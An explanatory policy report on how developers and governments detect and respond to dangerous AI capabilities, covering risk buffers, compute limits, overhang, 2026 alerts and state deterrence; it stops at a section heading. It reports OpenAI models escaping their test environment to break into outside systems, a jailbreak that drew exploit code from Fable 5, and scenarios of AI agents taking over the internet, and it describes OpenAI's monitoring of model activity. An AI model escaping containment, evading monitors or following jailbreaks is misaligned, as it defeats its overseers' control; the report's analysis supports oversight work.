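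A warning to defenders is easy to send but is the hardest step to take back. If a coordinator tells 200 power companies how a model breaks into their control systems, the method may reach an attacker, and a later correction won't help. The coordinator should therefore use the first message to tell the companies what to protect, and leave out how the attack works.

Delaying a release protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, but employees and internal agents can still use it. If the alert concerns internal use, the developer needs to restrict what the model can access, for example by cutting its network connections.

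The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. It would normally need to evaluate the model first, which could easily take longer than the lead time an alert provides. In the United States, no federal law written for AI gives officials an equivalent power, so they would have to use a law from another field, such as export control.

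A limit on research compute relies on the job records that Dean and Larsen proposed. The company could recover part of the cost by using many of the freed chips to serve customers. A full pause is more expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over 30 days, not counting any lost lead over competitors.

The plan also has to specify what evidence would justify ending each measure. Measures that cause little disruption can expire after a month or two unless somebody renews them. A pause is harder to end, because a dangerous model does not become safer with time unless someone improves the safeguards.

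### Buffers borrowed from bank regulation

A fixed trigger imposes a requirement all at once. Mehta's proposal for models that companies use internally adds requirements that grow with the risk, much as regulators made banks hold more capital against riskier loans after the 2008 crisis. Developers would have to spend more on testing and audits, and accept tighter restrictions, when a model could do more damage or they know less about it. Three measures determine how much is required.

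Two of them are the scores described earlier. ECAR (Effective Compute-at-Risk) multiplies effective compute (*C*), autonomy (*A*) and reach (*R*), and CRTH (Cumulative Red-Team Hours) weights testers' hours by independence and access. The third, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), runs from 0 to 1 and has no formula. It summarises how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and avoids misusing tools, under hostile prompts and on long tasks.

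Mehta's example is an invented Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a company. It has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an *A* of 0.70 and an *R* of 0.15, which give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has described the model's tools only in part, so *A* could be as high as 0.85, and *R* could be as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the top of each range:

$$3\times10^{26}\times0.85\times0.25\approx6.4\times10^{25}$$

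Testers spent 1,680 hours on Model X, but only 588 count:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

Model X fails on all three measures. An ECAR above 5 × 10²⁵ puts it in the strictest tier, where it needs at least 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.75. Its ARS is 0.62, because its behaviour gets less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Mehta stresses that all these thresholds are illustrative.

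The alert sets off four restrictions on the model. It may write only to approved parts of the network. It loses the ability to change code that feeds into the company's products until an independent auditor has checked that route. The company can't give it more users or tools, and independent evaluators must test it before anyone reconsiders its tier.

Mehta attributes the strict tier to the company's partial disclosure, but fully describing the tools wouldn't have been enough to avoid it. With *A* settled at 0.70 and the reach estimate, *R*, still at 0.25, the ECAR would be 5.25 × 10²⁵, just above the line. Settling *R* alone at 0.15 would lower the ECAR to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so in this example the easiest way to avoid the strict tier is to show exactly which systems the model can affect.

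The weights also give a company in a hurry a reason to allow independent testers more access. The company's own team would need another 1,373 hours to supply the missing 412 weighted hours. The safety institute would need 1,030 hours with its present access, but only 412 with full access to the model's internals.

### Safeguards that tighten when progress speeds up

Individual buffers can miss a danger that builds up across several companies at once. To catch this, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index, modelled on the credit-to-GDP gap that bank regulators watch. Its main input is how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers has risen over a recent period of a few weeks to a few quarters. The index also uses two faster inputs, which are models crossing thresholds on dangerous-capability tests and the slope of scores on tests of AI agents.

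When the index rose, the coordinator would have to say publicly whether it would raise the required buffers and why, but it could decide either way. Mehta calls this "guided discretion". Requirements would relax when progress slowed, which might help them survive a change of government. A dangerous test result could still trigger tighter controls on a model immediately, regardless of the index.

The main input can fail to show a rise in autonomy across all leading models. Mehta measures *A* against the most autonomous system seen so far, and *R* against the most widely deployed one. If every leading model became twice as autonomous in the same quarter, each would keep its old value of *A*, and the combined ECAR would change only if effective compute or relative reach also changed. To detect the rise, a coordinator would have to rely on the two supplementary inputs or measure autonomy on a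 fixed scale.

Mehta expects companies to game the measures, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. This would be harder with standard tables for *A* and *R*, outside audits, and publication of both the company's figures and the standard ones. Developers might also rush to cross a threshold before stricter rules take effect, or hide their progress.

False assurance may be the more serious problem. ECAR multiplies three estimates, two of which depend on judgement, and a precise-looking result can persuade people that the risk is under control. Mehta concedes that the system could look rigorous without the conditions that make bank rules work. A bank's balance sheet has to add up and markets constantly reprice its risk, but neither check exists for an AI model's capabilities. Mehta proposes testing the measures in a pilot. That is reasonable for research,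 but a government shouldn't yet take expensive action based on these numbers alone.

The coordinator could also become a threat. Officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand hidden access to models, or punish developers that had lost political favour. Mehta would limit by law what the government may do with the data, leave model weights and user data out of reports, let courts review decisions, and make the system expire unless legislators renew it. These protections need to exist from the start, because a later government can inherit a voluntary reporting system and make it compulsory.

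### A common limit on loss

Pachocki prefers a limit that each developer could measure before reinforcement learning begins. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects further transformative capabilities once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's measure. He can't say which capabilities these will be, and fears that nobody may be testing for them. He also expects current ways of auditing models to become less reliable. He therefore thinks developers should agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

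There is little time to agree on such a limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, and OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, it would take about five months to reach 0.70 and six to reach 0.68. OpenAI's next internal model already has lower loss, as Mowshowitz notes, so the real time left is probably shorter. The milestone is a research result that nobody can schedule. If it took two years, companies would have to hold back for about a year and a half, and their incentive to declare that they had reached it would keep growing.

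A common limit also requires measuring loss in the same unit for every model. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per piece. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one cuts the passage into 130 pieces and the other into 200, their average losses per piece are 0.77 and 0.50. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was easy.

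Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared limits, but one of his objections to using loss as the measure was that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) links this concern to Anthropic's thousands of reinforcement learning environments and its evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

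Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project share many of Kaplan's objections. They think later training alone may be enough to turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build stronger systems despite the cap. They still support the proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. A crude standard would slow progress somewhat, and companies could improve it once it existed.

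Kaplan and Larsen's group therefore disagree less about loss than about what to do until better measures are ready. The case for starting with loss is good because the measure exists and two companies have now published it, but it depends on treating a cap on loss as temporary. If the cap displaced work on the other measures, developers could make rapid progress through reinforcement learning while appearing to hold back.

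### Overhang

Progress can also build up during a limit and arrive all at once when the limit ends, which researchers call overhang. If a company can't train a stronger model but keeps discovering better methods, it can use all of them in the first model it trains afterwards. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic is concerned that labs could spend the time during a limit finding better ways to train.

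A simple model shows how much a training limit's effect depends on what it covers. Suppose capability normally rises by two points a month, the limit lasts six months, and the company then needs three months to train a model using everything it has learned.

| Research that continues during the limit | Points stored up | Gain in the next three months | Pace compared with normal | Delay remaining after nine months |
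|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 1× | 6 months |
| Half | 6 | 12 | 2× | 3 months |
| All | 12 | 18 | 3× | None |

In the last row, the limit holds capability down for six months, but evaluators then have to deal with nine months' worth of progress in three months. Stopping all research would avoid this, though no company could stop it completely. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little compute as negligible in their definition of capabilities activities, so researchers could keep developing ideas on paper under a compute limit.

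Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI leaves resources in reserve. A limit on research compute leaves chips that a company can quickly move back to research, and a delayed release leaves a strong model inside the company. Unused methods carry an extra risk because a rival that isn't bound by the limit can steal them.

By Larsen and colleagues' reasoning, overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst does more damage than the extra time prevents, so it isn't a decisive objection to slowing down. Amodei argues that this time has become more valuable because current models give safety researchers a great deal to study, whereas those of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous AI would behave. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

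Lifting a limit gradually would spread out the burst. A company might first train a model that used half the stored progress, and evaluators would test it before the company trained the next one. That schedule needs to be in the original agreement, because every company will want to move first once the limit ends.

### Planning for many kinds of crisis

A trigger is useful only for a danger that somebody can describe in advance. Mengesha and colleagues (August 2026) recommend preparing abilities that a government could use in many kinds of crisis. They cite the UK as a warning. An influenza pandemic topped its national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, so they had the wrong plan despite a good guess about the kind of disaster.

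Their method starts with scenarios, such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers. Officials ask who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers it would need to shut the machines down. They can answer these questions without estimating how likely the scenario is. The researchers choose scenarios that differ as much as possible along three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether somebody intended the harm. This gives eight combinations for each of four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

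They then list abilities as pairs of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". For each scenario, they ask whether the ability applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. Finally, they rate its likely effectiveness and side effects.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy. But when the team counted only abilities that would stop a crisis by themselves, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system.

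The pilot also suggested that governments could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis with existing institutions, but were less ready for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance of all 12 working would be only 0.9¹², or about 28%. The team makes clear that, with so few raters, these results mainly show what a full study could find.

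A trigger helps officials decide when to act, but they also need broad preparation to be able to contain a model. A government that had no trigger but knew which agency could cut off access to rented computers would respond faster to an unexpected danger than one with a perfect trigger and no such agency.

### The cost of waiting for clear evidence

Governments often want proof before they restrict an industry, but for AI, the evidence may become clear only after they have lost much of their ability to act on it. David Collingridge made the general point in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control early, when people know least about its effects, and hardest to control once those effects are obvious.

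Several changes could make AI harder for a government to control. As methods improve, more organisations can build a dangerous model on fewer chips. If somebody steals or publishes a model's weights, the government can't recall every copy. Hospitals, banks and ministries may come to depend on systems that officials would need to switch off. Amodei also worries that within 6–12 months a group of AI agents like the one behind the Hugging Face attack could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. Ordering the developer to shut down its systems wouldn't stop those agents. Central banks can put money into a failing financial system, but Mehta sees no comparable remedy once a misaligned AI has spread.

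Official procedures can add to the delay. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated chance below one in 100,000 a year. This makes it hard to include a danger that nobody can yet estimate.

The argument for early restraint could justify restricting almost any new technology. Amodei himself thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, and heavy early rules can leave only the largest companies able to comply. But legislators could pass a narrow law now, while the companies still need large, visible data centres, and wait for stronger evidence before using it. The law would allow a temporary limit after a defined alert, with review by a court and an expiry date. The expiry date matters because the power could still be abused in the way Mehta describes.

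### Rehearsing the response

A written plan can name an official who has since left, or rely on a power that a court would reject. Exercises expose such errors before a real alert. For the invented case, organisers might give the analysts a score of 184 on a Monday morning and compress the next 30 days into two. On the second morning, the developer could insist that the questions had leaked, and the person authorised to delay the release could be on a flight. Observers would record when each team received the message, who made the decision and whether anyone waited for permission they didn't need.

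Some measures also need a technical drill. The head of security should withdraw copying rights from a test group, confirm that its members can no longer copy the model, and then restore access. A company could practise a pause by stopping a small training run and resuming it from the last saved copy. These drills show how quickly a measure works and whether the company can undo it.

Mehta's planned exercises cover an employee trying to steal an internal agent, an attack on the software used for training, and several companies' models improving sharply at once. They would measure how long a coordinator takes to sort the report, whether defenders adopt the recommended protection, how long an intruder remains in the system, and how good the disclosure is. Comparing teams that use the plan with teams that respond as they do now would show whether the plan helps.

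Mehta has not yet run them, and no developer or government appears to have published an exercise that followed a capability alert through to a decision. The nearest evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about companies and states developing advanced AI. After 43 games, its facilitators reported in 2024 that races between players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. This finding supports agreeing on joint measures early, but the players knew it was a game, and they weren't testing specific alarm levels or legal powers.

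A few successful exercises would prove little about reliability. If ten realistic drills all finished within the lead time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Failed drills are more useful because each one shows something to fix, but only if somebody then fixes it. In 2016, the UK rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that its plans were inadequate. When COVID-19 arrived just over three years later, officials had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations.

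## What companies and governments did after alerts in 2026

Three alerts in 2026 led a government or a company to act within weeks at most. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. OpenAI paused part of its own training that summer, and in December US agencies told the operators of sensitive networks to replace their encryption sooner. All three alerts concerned cybersecurity, and none began with a measurement of compute or a capability index. They are therefore better evidence of how people check, pass on and respond to alerts than of how well anyone detects a change in the pace of AI development.

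### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) writes that the United States now has a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. It started as a voluntary scheme. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to create a framework through which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market.

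Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations defending their own software. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

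*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. The government then learned of it almost by accident on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber skills of every leading developer's models.

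Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the latest model. A source at Anthropic says the company was given 90 minutes in a 1 p.m. call and told only of a "national security threat". The formal letter, which came at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. This would have shut out some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

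Officials said they feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details and the company had received only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that no interagency review had taken place and that this type of letter didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

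Outsiders can't check that evaluation. Two days before the withdrawal, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an order to the department's testing body to stop publishing its findings on leading models. The jailbreak may also have triggered the controls without being the underlying reason for them. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied that the controls were connected to that dispute, according to Fortune (2026).

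### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it had become unavailable.

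By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique Amazon found in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government early access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. Steptoe, a law firm, describes such commitments as conditions of the return.

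Amazon was right that the jailbreak worked, but there is much weaker evidence for the danger that officials inferred from it. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and every one produced the same demonstration. An attacker gains little by jailbreaking Fable 5 to get something that a weaker, publicly available model will provide. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but independent security experts made the same point in an open letter to the administration. The alert was a false alarm unless the government's unpublished tests found something worse.

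The comparison with other models was quick, and Anthropic had run a version of it by the evening of 12 June. A coordinator who waited to see it before acting would probably have been delayed by a day, whereas the withdrawal took almost three weeks to undo.

Nobody has published a total cost. Anthropic said the order recalled a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". OpenAI was also affected, as it had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request it offered only a limited preview, and officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner.

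### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and has kept it secret. Conner's open questions include which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, went to court on 1 September to obtain the framework and its legal basis. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November the administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

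Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Kessler's testimony supports this. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

A court may strike down those tools. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress and regulators never designed export law for AI systems that the public uses online. An essay for the Harvard Law Review discusses another option, in which Commerce would add the models to its list of controlled goods. The category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the department rescinded in May 2025.

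The framework's one strength as an early-warning arrangement is that it provides thirty days of access before release, as much lead time as the analysts had in the invented case. But a developer that doesn't know the alarm level can't prepare for it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat two companies alike. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position in June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

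### OpenAI's pause

In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into outside systems. On 7 August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. "Critical" is a threshold in the company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI found the problem, judged it and chose the response itself. It explained the response publicly on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

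Immediately after the escape, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant part of the work on Astra were still on hold.

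OpenAI had previously monitored what it considered its riskiest work, but not every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't prove within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

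Pausing an hour after a suspicion arises is very fast. Like the 11-day limit in the if-then commitment described earlier, the rule specifies in advance what happens when the evidence remains unclear.

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it watches, but a much smaller share of the company's total compute. If the monitored work took 30% of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would take about 6%. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. The company says that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" but gives no figure for the pause. At the $4.8 million a day estimated earlier for 100,000 idle chips, two weeks would cost about $67 million. OpenAI could give some of its paused chips other work, so this is only a rough cost for a full stop.

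The July escape was real, but the alert failed as an early warning because it came after the harm had begun. The Astra alert is harder to judge because "could not rule out" is a much weaker finding than "has reached". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that finding. The release doesn't prove the alert wrong, because stronger safeguards can make a dangerous model safer to sell.

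Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to Constantin. The two companies could both have been right if Anthropic's safeguards were already better. But they had no common alarm level, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had better safeguards or was willing to accept more risk.

### The encryption warning

Much of the encryption that protects the internet depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Governments were already replacing it with post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such machines. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), President Trump ordered US agencies in June to move their most important systems to the new cryptography by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use.

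On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). Two days later the NSA, CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had told the government of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems" already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies added that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

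The same day, the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It told operators to find and remove algorithms the government has not approved. It also asked for cryptographic agility, the ability to swap an algorithm quickly if somebody finds a weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Apple were among the companies that backed the call in a joint statement, according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026).

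Of the three alerts, this one came closest to the model of finders, coordinators and defenders. The companies told the government privately, and Anthropic also showed its results to the outside cryptographers of the Cryptography Incident Review Group before publishing them. Nobody has said when the private reports arrived, so the agencies' response time is unknown. The agencies did not estimate the cost, but much of it would come from moving up spending that the June order already required.

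A warning can be urgent even if no attack is possible yet. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose an agency needs four years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay secret for ten years. Messages it sends with the old encryption at the end of the fourth year must stay secret until year 14, so a method of attack discovered before then would expose some of them.

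### Why the encryption warning is hard to judge

The agencies named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms, so the public can't check the evidence behind the warning and has to guess from its wording. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few systems, or widespread in several years. The guidance suggests a longer key, such as 3,072 bits, for systems that must keep using RSA, a common older encryption method. A longer key does little against a large quantum computer, so the advice might mean that attacks with ordinary computers have improved. But the NSA's older standards already called for keys of that length, and the guidance doesn't say that anyone has weakened RSA.

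Experts could examine Anthropic's findings, and they doubted the urgency. The review group noted that the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to change algorithms quickly. It is unclear whether the agencies were responding to Anthropic's work, since their statement referred to several companies.

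Anthropic's findings also concern the replacement. The leading post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest to a given location. A structured lattice follows a repeating pattern that makes keys smaller and encryption faster but might also give attackers a shortcut. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

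The NSA was therefore telling operators to move quickly to lattice-based cryptography just as it had begun to look slightly less secure. The agency left the lattice standards unchanged. In slides from March, Stern (2026) had listed ML-KEM and ML-DSA as the general-purpose choices for national security systems and anticipated no major revisions. The list also includes signature methods that don't use lattices, but only for software and firmware.

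Moving from RSA to the lattice standards still seems the better choice, because a large quantum computer would break RSA and nobody has a practical attack on the lattice standards. That could change if AI finds further weaknesses in them before such a computer exists. An operator that can easily switch algorithms can adapt to either outcome, but one that builds ML-KEM permanently into its hardware may have to replace the equipment. The NSA's advice could be right even if its concern about AI proves exaggerated, because quantum computers justify most of the work, whereas the withdrawal of Fable 5 had no comparable second reason to support it.

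### What worked and what people improvised

| | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's training | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm level | None published | "Critical" threshold for Astra | None published |
| Check before acting | Government tests, results secret | Internal tests | Outside review of Anthropic's findings |
| Route of the alert | A remark on a call about something else | Inside the company | Private reports to the government |
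| Response | Export controls | Partial pause and wider monitoring | Faster work on an existing plan |
| Time | About a day to withdraw, 19 to restore | Some work stopped at once; two-week pause | Two days after Anthropic's publication; otherwise unknown |
| Known cost | Lost access; more blocked requests | About 20% of the compute monitored; delays | No estimate |
| Was the alert sound? | Jailbreak real, special danger doubtful | Escape real, Astra unresolved | Not yet known |

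Detection by outsiders worked well in June, when Amazon's researchers found a flaw within days of the launch and reported it to the company that could fix it. Private disclosure worked in the encryption case, at least to the extent that several companies came forward and the agencies passed on a warning. The NSA could also respond quickly because it had a list of approved algorithms and a migration already under way. OpenAI had direct control of the machines it needed to stop.

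Officials largely improvised the June response. They had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, used a legal power from another field, and went almost directly to one of the most disruptive measures on the ladder. They had no published condition for ending it, so the models could return only after one agency after another approved Anthropic's changes. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same.

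OpenAI had set its threshold in advance, but the measures it took went beyond its plan. The company said the signals required a broader approach than its current framework.

At a panel on the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports were insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting and a government response prepared in advance. The June case strongly supports preparing a response in advance. The evidence for mandatory reporting is more mixed, because voluntary reports reached the government before the encryption warning and no company in these cases is known to have stayed silent.

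Three cases are too few to show how reliable such alerts are. If one of the three was false and they were a random sample, the true share of false alerts could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%, at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, because the public hears mainly about alerts that lead to visible action, not those that a company dismissed, correctly or not. Nobody can tell how much harm the measures prevented, because that depends on what attackers would have done with Fable 5 and what OpenAI's models would have done without the pause.

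## Alerts between rival states

In the three alerts of 2026, the people who had to act could phone a developer, test a model or stop a machine. A government that notices a sudden advance in a rival country needs the rival's consent to do any of these. It also has little reason to believe the rival's explanation, and its strongest preventive measure is to attack that country.

Waiting for a second signal also helps less between rival states. In the earlier calculation, a second independent signal raised the probability of real danger from 27% to 87%. But a rival that wants to mislead observers can falsify both signals, and their agreement is then weak evidence of danger.

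### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states will threaten sabotage in this situation anyway, and that the threat could help keep the peace. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back from attacking because the victim could still destroy them in return. The argument has four steps:

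1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, could dominate all others and perhaps even neutralise their nuclear weapons.
2. No rival could trust a promise not to use it that way, so rivals would treat a project nearing that point as a threat to their survival.
3. Rivals could disrupt such a project, because it needs huge data centres that are hard to hide and most developers have weak security. Their options run from quietly corrupting a training run to cyberattacks and missile strikes.
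4. Expecting this, no state openly tries to get there alone, and all have a reason to negotiate.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state attacks a rival's AI project before it becomes dangerous. Warning is therefore far more important than in nuclear deterrence, and a state has to judge an unfinished project rather than recognise missiles already in flight.

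In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to give anyone confidence in a disarming first strike, because nobody could rehearse such an attack and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its controls off any network. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that what leaders believe about AI matters more than whether it is true, since they act on those beliefs.

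In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney turns the argument into a forecast with China as the worried state. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delay US development by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

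### Visibility, a line and enough time

The threat works only if a state can see its rival's project, recognise when it crosses a line, and still have time to act.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes how observation could lead to both false alarms and missed advances. US analysts might see China stockpiling chips and infer a race to superintelligence when China was preparing a national cloud service. They might also watch the chips closely but miss a new model design. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior US officials in January 2025 partly because its advances lay in algorithms. Satellite images would also not show a developer moving its chips into research.

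Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a mistaken alert can do more harm if the state receiving it has prepared to strike. They argue more convincingly that spies can see things satellites miss, since security at most developers is "remarkably lax". A warning system that relies on lax security will get worse as developers protect themselves against theft.

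They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and a believable threat to obtain the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and build up to formal verification, which breaks the circle only if the espionage is good enough at the start.

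They propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human researchers. MIRI objects that AI's share of research rises smoothly, so a developer can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The dispute over whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace supports this objection. METR's evaluators could not resolve it even from inside the company, and a foreign intelligence service would have to answer a similar question from outside.

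Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can deter without being exact. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But a national blackout would be unmistakable, while observers could disagree about whether research had been automated at all. Their stronger reply is that a state can begin with minor sabotage to warn its rival that it has gone too far while there is still time to back down.

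Estimates of the time available to respond differ. MIRI considers automated research about the last point at which anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years between that point and superintelligence. Outsiders first saw evidence of the break in OpenAI's loss trend about nine months after it began. With a similar delay, they would have 15 months to respond if the transition from automated research to superintelligence took two years. If it took six months, it would be over before they noticed it.

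### Whether sabotage would stop a project

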